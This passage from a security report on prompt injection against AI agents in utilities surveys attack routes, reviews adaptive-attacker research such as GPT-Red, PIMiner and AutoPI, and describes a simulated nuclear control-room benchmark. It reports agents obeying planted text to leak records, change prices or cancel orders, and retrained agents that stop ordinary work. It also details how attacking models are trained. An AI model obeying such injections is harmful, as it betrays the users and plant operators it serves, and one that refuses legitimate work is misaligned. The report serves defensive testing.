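They also distinguish two measures of harm. Suppose a red team poisons 20 runs, each followed by ten ordinary sessions, and the attack succeeds in one session in each of eight runs. It has then succeeded in 40 per cent of runs but only 4 per cent of later sessions. The share of runs matters more when a single action could be catastrophic, while the share of sessions matters more when the harm is a nuisance that builds up slowly.

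A poisoned shift note could lead the waterworks assistant to record in its memory that the low-chlorine alarm on one tank is a known fault. Two weeks later, the assistant could play down a real alarm. A test that resets the assistant after every attempt cannot find this failure. Testers should remove the note, start a new session and run several simulated shifts before they inspect the memory.

### Messages from one agent to another

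In a system of several agents, one agent's output becomes another's input. Naik and colleagues studied a common arrangement in which a coordinating agent assigns work to specialist agents, including one that queried a staff database and another that sent emails. They planted text in a public field of the database and waited for a user with access to private records to ask a harmless question. The database agent read the text, fetched the private records and got the coordinator to have them emailed to the attacker.

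The access controls worked as designed throughout, because the request really came from a privileged user. At least one version of the attack worked on four of the five models tested, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them all. Naik and colleagues ran the test on a small office system they had built themselves, so the result shows that the attack path exists, but not how common it is.

A plant might have a maintenance agent that reads suppliers' tickets and a scheduling agent that books outages. An attacker who can write only to the tickets might still reach the outage calendar. The red team needs a record of every message between agents. It should look for the first message containing a request the user never made, since that is usually the best place for a new check.

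### Instructions in images and on signs

Some models process images, including any writing in them, so an attacker can inject a prompt by putting up a sign where a camera will see it. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that requires no access to the model, its text inputs or its users' questions. The sign must still be in the camera's view, at an angle and distance that keep the writing legible.

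*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a printed note can mislead models that plan a robot arm's actions from photographs. The task was to sort toy fruit and vegetables into baskets, with the note placed beside them. Some notes looked like ordinary labels, some changed the sorting rule, some contradicted the command, and some claimed to come from an operator or a safety system. The attacks succeeded 27.0 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent against Qwen3-VL-32B. The models only wrote plans and no arm moved, so the study leaves out any checks that a real robot's controls would add.

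When a model went wrong, it had almost always mentioned the note in its reasoning, but it also often mentioned the note and ignored it. Testers should record both whether a model notices a note and whether it obeys it, because the remedies differ. Hiding all text from the model was one of the defences that helped, but it would be awkward for an inspection robot that has to read equipment tags and gauges. A plant could test its robot with a false "out of service" notice and use a harmless notice in the same place for comparison.

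### Pressure over many turns

An attacker can also use a confidence trickster's methods, such as false authority, urgency and gradual escalation, through almost any of the routes above. Naik and colleagues planted texts that presented the theft as a compliance rule or as a step the agent had to complete before it could continue. In the robot study, false authority was one of the approaches that worked on all three models.

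Gradual escalation takes several messages in a conversation that the model remembers. At the waterworks, someone with a contractor's login might ask how the chlorine limits work, then discuss a hypothetical emergency, and finally ask for a draft dose "as agreed". No single message looks alarming, so a filter that checks messages one by one may pass them all. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) cites success rates of 90 to 99 per cent for attacks that split a harmful request across several turns, on models with downloadable weights. Researchers have also tried such pressure on AI operators in a simulated nuclear control room.

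The red team should note the turn at which the assistant first gives way, then send the final request in a fresh conversation. If the assistant refuses, the earlier turns probably mattered more than the request itself.

### False measurements contain no instruction

False data injection changes the measurements a model receives, whereas every attack so far plants text for it to misread. If someone alters a sensor so that the chlorine level reads low, the assistant recommends a higher dose. That is the right response to the reading, but following it makes the water unsafe. A filter that looks for instructions won't detect this attack, and a model that ignores every planted command is no safer against it.

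The attacker needs write access to a sensor, the gateway that collects its readings or the link between them. Control centres check for bad data, mostly by testing whether measurements agree. If 100 litres a second enter a pipe and the outflow meter shows 80, the check flags a problem, but an attacker who changes both meters to 80 will pass it. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2026) makes the same point about power grids, where coordinated changes that stay close to normal operation are much harder to detect than gross errors. It also notes that an attacker who controls only some of the sensors must keep the false readings consistent with the unaltered ones.

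*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) shows how a tester might decide how far to falsify an agent's input data. In its experiment, an agent tracked electricity demand, and a language model explained the agent's behaviour to people. The researchers shifted the demand readings by 600 megawatts, about 1.5 times the agent's usual forecasting error, for ten time steps. A much smaller shift would have been lost in the noise, and a much larger one would have set off a simple alarm. The hypothetical attacker wants the agent's estimate to drift while the explanations continue to report normal operation.

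Some attacks are hard to separate from prompt injection. In *RIPA* (2026), the attacker fakes a robot's range-sensor readings, and ordinary software turns them into a false sentence in the model's instructions, though the attacker never writes to the prompt. Watson and colleagues' false corrections are also a mixed case, since they combine a false value with a request to use it. Testers can tell the two kinds of attack apart by removing every request from the attack and trying it again. If it still works, a better instruction filter won't help.

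The red team has to judge the agent's proposal against the true state of the simulated plant, which the agent cannot see. It should also record whether the agent consulted an independent measurement before acting. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) examines this problem for safety gates on electricity grids.

### How a 2026 survey sorts the attacks

Attacks can also be classified by features other than their route. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 attack papers published up to October 2025. They classified the attacks by how the attacker made the planted text (the payload), how much the attacker knew about the model, and whether a person could see the payload.

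| Question | What the 37 papers used |
|---|---|
| How did the attacker make the payload? | 23 relied on human insight or simple rules: 16 handwritten templates, 4 unusual encodings or file layouts, 3 texts written by another model. 14 used automated search: 6 with the model's internal gradients, 8 by trial and error |
| What did the attacker know? | 9 assumed access to the model's internals; 28 saw only outputs or other outward effects |
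| Could a person see the payload? | 10 were visible; 27 were not: 11 disguised as odd-looking text, 10 buried in a large body of other material, 3 encoded, 3 hidden in images |

Wang and colleagues found that researchers were focusing less on attacks on bare models by someone with full access to them, and more on attacks on complete agents from outside, usually through data the agent reads. The newer findings are more relevant to a utility, because a criminal is unlikely to have a vendor's model weights but may well be able to send a complaint or edit a ticket.

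The survey also found that developers still tested defences mainly against handwritten templates, even though automated search produced 14 of the 37 attacks. Testing this way can make a weak system look secure, as CAISI's tests showed.

Only two of the 37 papers studied attacks meant to make a system unavailable, while 30 studied attacks meant to corrupt its behaviour. These counts reflect what researchers found interesting or easy to publish, so a utility shouldn't conclude that attacks on availability are rare. An assistant that stalls during a flood of alarms could do real damage, and researchers have barely studied how an attacker might cause such a stall.

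### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

Many security specialists say that developers can contain prompt injection but not eliminate it. They usually base this view on David C's argument that a model has no built-in boundary between data and instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says of its own browser agent that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, calls it an unsolved architectural problem in Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). Fogel also works for a security vendor, which benefits if customers are worried. OpenAI's admission is stronger evidence because it concerns a product the company wants people to trust.

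Pant and colleagues try to turn the argument into a proof. A language model converts each fragment of text into a list of numbers, using the same conversion whether the operator or an attacker wrote it. Suppose a detector then examines the model's internal state to work out where a passage came from. If trusted and untrusted passages are equally common, the lowest error rate any detector can achieve is

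*P* = ½(1 − *TV*)

*TV*, the total variation distance, measures how far the internal states of trusted and untrusted text differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.98, the best possible detector is still wrong 1 per cent of the time. Untrusted text also enters the same calculation that decides whether to refuse a request or call a tool. Training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can encode the same content in endless ways. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

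The conclusion is probably right, but the proof is weaker than it looks. The overlap is obvious for single words, since "the" appears in both kinds of text. For the later internal states that drive decisions, the proof relies on an assumed overlap. It shows that no model can always make the same decision when the same content is encoded in different ways. This is not quite the same as showing that no model can be immune to injection, because a model that obeyed every planted command in every encoding would meet the requirement. The proof also gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed, which could be very rarely.

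*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a similar result for filters that rewrite prompts before the model sees them. If a filter treats similar prompts similarly and leaves safe ones unchanged, it cannot make every output safe. But the result does not cover systems that can reject a prompt, and rejecting a few safe prompts is often acceptable in a plant.

The case for elimination starts from an older attack, SQL injection. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that programmers solved it with a structural fix, not by getting better at recognising hostile queries. They want the same for agents, with fixed rules outside the model deciding which actions may go ahead. Their company builds security tools on this principle, so they have a stake in the answer. Still, Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude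 such outside controls from their proof.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the rule that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In one design, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. A planted instruction then cannot add a call, but it can still change the contents of a permitted one, such as the body of an email.

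*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) goes further by splitting the work between two models. The first reads the untrusted text but cannot act on it. It can pass only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list to the second model, which acts. None of these can hold an instruction, and attack success fell to zero in three case studies. At the waterworks, the first model might reduce a customer's complaint to a category and a severity from 0 to 10. Instructions hidden in the complaint would not reach the second model, but the customer could still lie about the severity. The paper deliberately leaves false inputs out of scope, and a falsified chlorine reading would still get through because it is a valid number.

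Other gaps remain. Narisetty and colleagues note that controls on an agent's actions do not stop a person from acting on a misleading summary. Some jobs, such as booking a repair that a supplier's email asks for, require the agent to act on outside text. Fogel described attacks that a list of approved commands made easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a general-purpose model will ignore planted text, but an engineer can ensure that an agent never changes the dose, whatever it reads, by giving it no route to the dosing controller. So "contained but not eliminated" fairly describes injection into the model, but it is too pessimistic about consequences that the system's design can rule out.

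The same family of attack can enter a plant by several routes, and closing one leaves the others open. The table gives an example of each combination of family and route, with a dash where the route is unlikely.

| Family | Staff or contractor account | Public channel | Supplier channel | Site or field equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instructions | Question typed to the assistant | Message to a customer chatbot | Remote support session | Unlocked control-room terminal |
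| Hidden instructions | Work order or shift note | Complaint, web page or server log | Manual or datasheet | Device name that appears in an alarm |
| Poisoned tools | Unapproved tool that an employee installs | Listing in a tool directory | Update to a historian connector | – |
| Poisoned memory | False "known fault" in a shift note | Complaint that the assistant saves as a fact | Manual that it summarises into its notes | Alarm text that it stores |
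| Agent-to-agent messages | Ticket passed to a scheduling agent | Complaint passed to a maintenance agent | Supplier's agent that sends requests | Field agent that reports to a coordinator |
| Images and signs | Photo attached to a work order | Photo attached to a leak report | Scanned drawing | Notice in view of an inspection robot |
| Pressure over many turns | Long conversation with the assistant | Series of customer messages | Drawn-out support exchange | – |
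| False measurements | Reading typed in by hand | Tampered meter at a customer's premises | Altered data from a supplier's monitoring service | Compromised sensor or gateway |

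## Experiments with automated and adaptive attackers

Researchers measure how hard a known injection route is to use by building software that writes an injection, observes how the target responds and tries again. Almost all of this work is on general-purpose agents that send emails, book travel or edit code. Much of it uses two public test beds, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Each gives an agent simulated tools, an ordinary task and a planted instruction, and a program then checks whether the agent followed the planted instruction.

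### Why a fixed attack set goes stale

A *fixed attack set* consists of recorded attacks that testers replay unchanged against every system. Replaying them takes little effort, and the scores are easy to compare because every system faces the same text. Once developers know the set, they train models on it and tune filters to it, so later models may resist those patterns while remaining open to others. A low score can then mean either that the system is secure or that the test is out of date. Testers usually address this with an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker revises based on how the target and its defences respond.

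The gap between a fixed template and a trained attacker can be very large. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models with AgentDyn's standard template, which presents a planted message as an important instruction. They then attacked the same models with injections written by a small language model they had trained for the purpose, but never against any of the six.

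| Target | Standard template, one attempt | Trained attacker, one attempt | Trained attacker, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with the SecOPD defence | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |

The DeepSeek and Gemini models looked equally safe against the template, so its results would have given a buyer no reason to prefer either. The trained attacker, however, succeeded against one almost every time and against the other in about one in five tasks. A single template is about the weakest possible fixed set of attacks, and a larger set would presumably have found more weaknesses.

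Two teams attacked the Qwen model in the table, which its developers had trained with SecOPD specifically to resist adaptive injections. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that five fixed attacks succeeded against it 0.5 per cent of the time on average on AgentDojo. Two search programs, which rewrote each failed attack up to about 250 times, succeeded on 15 and 30 per cent of 40 tasks. Yin and colleagues' attacker reached a success rate of 87.1 per cent in ten attempts. Some of that rise comes from the tasks, since He and colleagues chose their 40 for being vulnerable and Yin and colleagues used a different test bed. But the strength of the attacker clearly matters a great deal, and readers will find it hard to interpret a published score without knowing it.

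In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences against adaptive attacks. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

Fixed attack sets are still worth keeping because they quickly show whether an old weakness has reopened after an update, and they let two teams check that they are measuring the same thing. However, they are poor evidence of how a system will handle someone who writes a new attack.

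### How an attacking model learns

Many of the strongest automated attackers use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs that scored well become more likely. The loop is simple:

1. The attacking model receives the user's task, the attacker's goal and a description of where its text will appear. It writes a group of candidate injections.
2. A program puts each candidate into the document or tool result and runs the target agent.
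3. A checker returns 1 if the agent did what the attacker wanted and 0 if it did not.
4. The training program compares the scores within the group and adjusts the attacking model's weights.

In a common version of step 4, each candidate gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *σ*

Here *r* is the candidate's score, and *m* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose two injections out of eight succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The adjustment makes text like the two successes more likely and text like the six failures less likely. Over many rounds, the model finds wording that works without instructions on what to try. The training requires only the result of each attack, not access to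 the target's internals.

This method has a weakness. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the attacker gets no guidance on what to write next. If the chance of success is *s* and a group contains *K* candidates, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ − *s*ᴷ

With 16 candidates per group, about 28 per cent of groups are useful when the success rate is 2 per cent, and fewer than 2 per cent are useful when it is 0.1 per cent. If no attack ever succeeds against the target, no groups are useful, however long the training runs.

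### Training against a target that never gives way

By 2026, leading models had become robust enough for this to matter. Yin and colleagues used two established methods for training attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Luna and the more robust Terra. Both methods had a final success rate of 0 per cent against both models. An evaluator who ran only these two methods might well have reported that the models withstood state-of-the-art adaptive attack.

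Yin and colleagues' solution was to train one attacker against a series of targets, each harder than the last. The attacker was a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The training tasks and the algorithm stayed the same throughout, and only the target changed. The choice of targets turned out to be critical:

| Targets in training order | Final test against | Success within ten attempts |
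|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 93.8% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 45.0% |

A step fails if the attacker starts with no successes against the next target. Yin and colleagues check for this by freezing the attacker and testing it on the next model before training it further. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed all 1,800 attempts against Terra. After training on Luna, it succeeded in 1.9 per cent of attempts, on 11 of the 180 tasks, which was still a weak attack but gave it enough successes to learn from.

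The injections also changed. After training on GPT-4o-mini, the attacker wrote long orders, in capitals, to abandon the user's task. Robust models reject such orders because they openly contradict the user's request. After the later stages, the attacker left the user's task intact and calmly described an extra step that had to be done first. At a plant, the equivalent would look much like the procedure changes that maintenance staff read every week. A filter tuned to commands and threats would probably miss it.

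The attackers' skill carried over to other models, as the first table shows, and to AgentDojo, where their success rate within ten attempts was 72.5 per cent against Luna and 29.9 per cent against Terra. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that three stages of such training take at least 78 hours of processor time on their hardware. A criminal group could afford that, though practising on commercial models costs extra. Operators who base their test budget on what a plausible attacker would spend should therefore assume that the attacker can do this training.

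### Training the attacker and the defender together

OpenAI trained its own attacker on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) used *self-play*, in which the attacker and several defending models train at the same time. The attacker therefore has to find new attacks as the defenders learn to resist the old ones. It earns a reward when an attack succeeds. A defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task, so it cannot earn the reward by refusing to work.

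GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the later reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. It may change only what a realistic outsider could, typically one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and an attack that breaks this rule scores zero. Before submitting an attack, GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender, read the responses and revise. With the same number of queries, an attacker that revises this way succeeds more often than one that makes independent attempts.

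One attack GPT-Red found uses text that imitates the target model's private reasoning. The target treats the text as its own earlier thoughts and acts on it. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2 per cent of these attacks when the attacker typed them directly to the model. OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, which resisted 95.9 per cent.

Other results for GPT-5.6 depend on how new the attack is. It resisted every human-written attack in a set from a public competition in late 2025. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, just under 4 per cent succeeded. Wallace and colleagues also trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. Across this and other held-out sets, it resisted between half and 89 per cent of attacks. The training helped, but a determined attacker could still find many attacks that work.

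OpenAI used the same attacker to train the model and to grade it, so the model may have learned to resist that attacker's habits in particular. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because OpenAI has released neither GPT-Red nor its full recipe. The nearest independent check is by Yin and colleagues, whose attacker had a 45.0 per cent success rate against Terra. That figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 4 per cent, because the tasks and scoring differ. The GPT-5.6 models also vary widely in robustness. Against Sol, the most robust, Yin and colleagues' attacker achieved 7.3 per cent in ten attempts without having trained on it. Even so, their attacker found many successful attacks, though it is far smaller than GPT-Red and was trained differently. A utility should want at least one test by an attacker that played no part in the model's training.

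### Attackers that search without retraining

Many red teams cannot retrain an attacking model, but they can give it written guidance on how to attack without changing its weights. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, an agent that keeps a library of attack strategies in text files. Each file records how a strategy works, which targets and tasks it suits, and when it has failed. For a new task, one component selects a few relevant files. Another writes an injection and revises it over about ten attempts, using the results of earlier attempts on that task and lessons from other tasks in the same batch. After the batch, a third component updates the library.

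PIMiner's attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 42.9 per cent of test scenarios on IPI Arena, a benchmark built from the competition scenarios, and 40.0 per cent on AgentDojo. Against GPT-5.1, the figures were 61.9 and 53.3 per cent. The test sets had only 21 and 30 scenarios respectively, so these rates are imprecise. The 42.9 per cent is nine successes out of 21, which is compatible with a true rate of about 25 to 63 per cent. The models are also about a year old. A more lasting advantage for a plant is that its engineers could read PIMiner's library and identify which strategies make sense in their documents, which they cannot do with a trained model's weights.

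Damianakis and Psounis object that all these attackers aim for as many successes as possible. An attacker can achieve a high success rate by using one trick everywhere. The result is then weak evidence of how the system handles other tricks, and the system's security depends on how well it resists the most effective one. They cite Google's own testing, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios, but only 36 per cent when the attacker had to stick to one technique that fakes the structure of a conversation. The general attacker had been free to use that technique but had not made full use of it.

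Their program, AutoPI, works through a published list of 132 specific techniques, grouped into 34 broader ones. For each scenario, a language model writes one injection per technique. If an injection fails, the same model diagnoses why and writes a different version using the same technique. AutoPI needs no training and can also skip the list and refine one strong starting attack.

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with PIMiner and the *Climbing the Hill* attacker on 949 AgentDojo scenarios. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, a model with freely available weights. Every attacker could use the same amount of computing power, including any training, because one PIMiner attempt uses more than 20 times as much as one AutoPI attempt. The count of techniques comes from longer runs.

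| Attacker | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Climbing the Hill* | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, refining one strong attack | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, working through the list | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |

The attacker with the highest success rate claimed some kind of authority in over 99 per cent of its successes. AutoPI broke half as many scenarios when it worked through the list, but it broke them in more ways. A red team can use the success rate to see whether a system can fail, but will learn more about what to repair from the last column.

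AutoPI has an advantage in that column because the list that guides its search also defines the categories. Damianakis and Psounis therefore had a separate model label every attack with its source hidden, and also compared the texts without using the list. AutoPI still produced the most techniques when every attacker contributed the same number of successes. The comparison without the list was less clear, and PIMiner was level or ahead over the full set of scenarios.

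The attackers had less success against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The old fixed template broke 4 of 97 scenarios, PIMiner and the *Climbing the Hill* attacker each broke 5, and AutoPI broke 6. The paper's headline claim of 20 to 50 per cent higher success on this target therefore reflects a difference of one or two scenarios. Several hundred adaptive attempts per scenario sometimes add very little against a robust model, though none of these attackers had trained on Haiku.

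### When a larger haul gives a weaker defence

*PIPETTE*, a paper by He and colleagues, describes an experiment in which training on a larger collection of red-team attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz (2026) reported the experiment in November in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. The result contradicts the assumption developers make when they feed a red team's attacks back into training, that more attacks make a stronger model.

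He and colleagues ran PISmith and RL-Hammer on 560 practice tasks against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B. Against Qwen, PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, compared with 33 per cent and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. They then retrained fresh copies of each model on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by having the model imitate correct behaviour. Finally, they tried three new attacks on 40 other tasks. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks. The last column is for attacks collected by He and colleagues' own method.

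| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows, but most of the evidence for this finding comes from the first row. For Llama, PISmith had collected only 112 more injections than RL-Hammer, and the results differ by one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The experiment also does not show that retraining made the models worse than before, because it compares two retrained models with each other.

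An experiment described by Damianakis and Psounis comes closer to showing harm. Researchers added automatically generated attacks, most of them based on two templates, to a model's training, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent.

He and colleagues explain that the attacker earns the same reward for repeating a trick as for finding a new one. Once it has a trick that works, such as announcing that the user's task is already complete, it uses the trick everywhere, which researchers call *mode collapse*. Both programs include a bonus for variety, but the bonus depends on wording, so an attacker can collect it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The defender then trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks, so it learns to recognise those but gets little practice with anything else.

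To test this, He and colleagues used a language model to sort the attacks by strategy. They measured how well the strategies in each collection explained a set of attacks that neither program had produced. For both programs, the score levelled off or fell early in training, even though both kept producing successful attacks. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and He and colleagues do not say repetition is the only cause.

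Their remedy changes what the attacker earns. PIPETTE keeps a running list of known strategies and adds a bonus of

*S* × (1 − *E*)

*S* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it does not, and *E* runs from 0 to 1 according to how fully the known strategies explain the attack. Reworded versions of a known strategy and novel attacks that fail both score close to zero. PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three for both models, and it gave the strongest defence in every row of the table. A large collection therefore does not in itself harm the defence, provided the attacks work in different ways.

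Two other systems also encourage variety. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of attacks when it faced a single defender, and they prevented this by training it against many. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) is designed to expose injections already hidden in an agent's data. It temporarily blocks each one it finds so that it has to search for others.

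Training a model to resist injection through one route can also make it more vulnerable through another. Damianakis and Psounis note that when Anthropic trained a model to recognise instructions in tool results, early versions became more likely to obey instructions in text that a user had pasted in. At a waterworks, such an assistant might ignore a planted instruction when it fetches a supplier's email itself, but follow the same instruction when an operator pastes the email into the chat.

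Retraining can also make an agent worse at ordinary work. With no attack present, Llama-8B completed 40 per cent of AgentDojo tasks before retraining and 15 per cent after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks. An agent can learn that stopping is the safe response to anything that looks like an instruction, and maintenance documents are full of instructions. PIPETTE's training method avoids most of this loss. It rewards the agent for checking that each action serves the user's request, and it scores individual fragments of the agent's output as well as the final result. Llama-8B completed 41 per cent of the tasks after this training.

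Two adaptive searches of up to about 250 attempts succeeded on no more than 10 per cent of the 40 tasks against any of three models hardened with PIPETTE. That is a good result, but both searches used a small attacking model that had not been trained in prompt injection. SecOPD also looked fairly strong against those searches, but a trained attacker then succeeded against it in most tasks, and PIPETTE has not yet been tested against one.

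### People against programs

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from the late-2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. They removed the attack a person had written and asked a model to write a replacement. GPT-5.5, with no special training and no chance to practise on the defender, did about as well as the people. It did better when it could test its drafts first, and GPT-Red did best by a wide margin.

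This comparison favours the program in some ways. GPT-Red could revise its attack against the model that would be scored, while the people's attacks were already written. People had also designed the scenarios, chosen the goals and decided where the attack text would go. Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better at everything, since people may think of situations or types of attack that GPT-Red would not try. Other researchers independently found the attack that imitates a model's reasoning at around the same time as GPT-Red, which shows how close people and the program can be.

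People can also adapt their attacks, as the red-teamers in CAISI's tests did when they wrote new ones for a particular model. Programs can keep trying for longer and repeat the tests after an update. At a plant, it probably makes sense for people to choose which losses to test for, which documents to use and which ideas to start from, and for programs to search for variations. An automated attacker given the goal of exposing a password will not find that a false note about a standby pump is more dangerous.

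GPT-Red has also attacked a system that handles physical goods, though only a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where an AI agent set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red practised in a simulation, then sent the real agent a message that seemed to come from a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item costing more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. An attacker could practise in the same way on a rough copy of a plant's assistant, perhaps built from a supplier's product demonstration.

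### From office tasks to a plant

None of the other experiments had physical consequences. The agents handled emails, bookings and code, and the harm was usually complete as soon as the agent made a tool call. At a waterworks, a bad chlorine setting would still have to get past an operator and a controller. The attackers also planted text and never falsified a measurement, so even an agent with a perfect score could be vulnerable to false data injection.

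Several of the set-ups favour the attacker. AutoPI, PIMiner and the *Climbing the Hill* attacker are all told what the user has asked for and what the injection should achieve, and failed attempts raise no alarm. A real outsider would often have to guess the task, and repeated suspicious work orders might well attract attention. Damianakis and Psounis say that their figures do not estimate the risk from real-world attackers.

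Definitions of success also differ. On AgentDojo, an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task, even if the user notices at once. IPI Arena usually also requires the agent to conceal what happened from the user. The stricter rule is closer to what an attacker needs when a person must approve the action. Some attacks fail only because the agent is unable to do what the attacker asked, so these failures are not evidence of security. Damianakis and Psounis therefore estimated a ceiling on the attack success rate by giving the agent each planted task openly as the user's request and counting how many it could complete.

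A utility can borrow the method without relying on the published rates. It would run an adaptive attacker against its own copy of the system and count an attack as successful only if the water in the simulated plant leaves the permitted range. Successes would then be rare, and the attacker might learn nothing, as happened with Terra. The red team could use a similar remedy, letting the attacker practise with the approval step and the controller's limits switched off, then restoring them one at a time. The team would also learn how much each check contributes.

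## Attacks on AI operators in a simulated nuclear control room

In a simulated plant, researchers can require something to go wrong in the plant itself before they count an attack as successful. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), from the South Korean company AIM Intelligence and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, describes a simulated nuclear control room in which language models are the operators. The researchers ran one experiment with new attacks written for each model and another with recorded attacks. The same pair of models ranked in opposite orders in the two experiments.

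### The plant and its crew

The simulator tracks 14 quantities, such as coolant pressure and containment temperature, and updates them by fixed rules at each time step. It uses them, along with alarms and equipment states, to work out the condition of six critical safety functions:

- control of the nuclear reaction
- removal of heat from the core
- a working heat sink
- an intact coolant circuit
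- an intact containment building
- control of radioactivity

Each function is intact, degraded or lost. An attack succeeds if any function is lost, and the run then stops. No language model judges success, so an attack does not succeed merely by getting an operator to write something alarming.

Five agents run the plant. The senior reactor operator has final command. The reactor operator and turbine operator each run one side of the plant, and a field operator does minor jobs. A safety adviser reviews the others' decisions. The same model plays all five roles in every run, so the adviser may well share the weaknesses of the crew it checks.

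A fixed table assigns each action one of six approval levels, or forbids it, based on the type of action, the equipment it affects and the state of the plant. A major adjustment to safety equipment is level 3 in normal operation and level 4 in an emergency. Bypassing a safety system is always forbidden. Because the agents do not set the level, an attacker cannot get a dangerous action approved by persuading an agent to call it routine.

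Minor actions take effect at once, while more serious ones need approval from a simulated human who follows fixed rules. Lee and colleagues say this simulated human is not a full model of an operator, so the results don't show whether a real supervisor would catch a bad request. They built the simulated plant from public regulatory documents, without data from a real reactor. The results concern how a group of agents behaves under attack, not how a reactor would respond.

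### How the attacker reaches the crew

The attacker can send messages through four channels, each representing a different kind of access:

- an outsider who sends regulatory notices or work requests
- an impostor who claims to be a manager or maintenance worker
- a compromised supplier who sends advisories or draft procedures
- a compromised auxiliary agent whose output the operators may consult

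The attacker cannot read the operators' instructions, join their internal messages or touch the controls.

A session lasts up to ten turns, with one attack message per turn. After each message, the attacker learns whether a check blocked it, which agents reacted, how many alarms are active and whether any safety function was disturbed. The attacker also sees a short excerpt of the agents' messages. For example, if the reactor operator asks for a procedure number, an attacker posing as the plant manager could supply a false one in the next message.

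An automated attacker wrote the messages using the language model DeepSeek-V4-flash. Its strategies were false authority, urgency, gradual escalation and attempts to extract or exploit hidden information.

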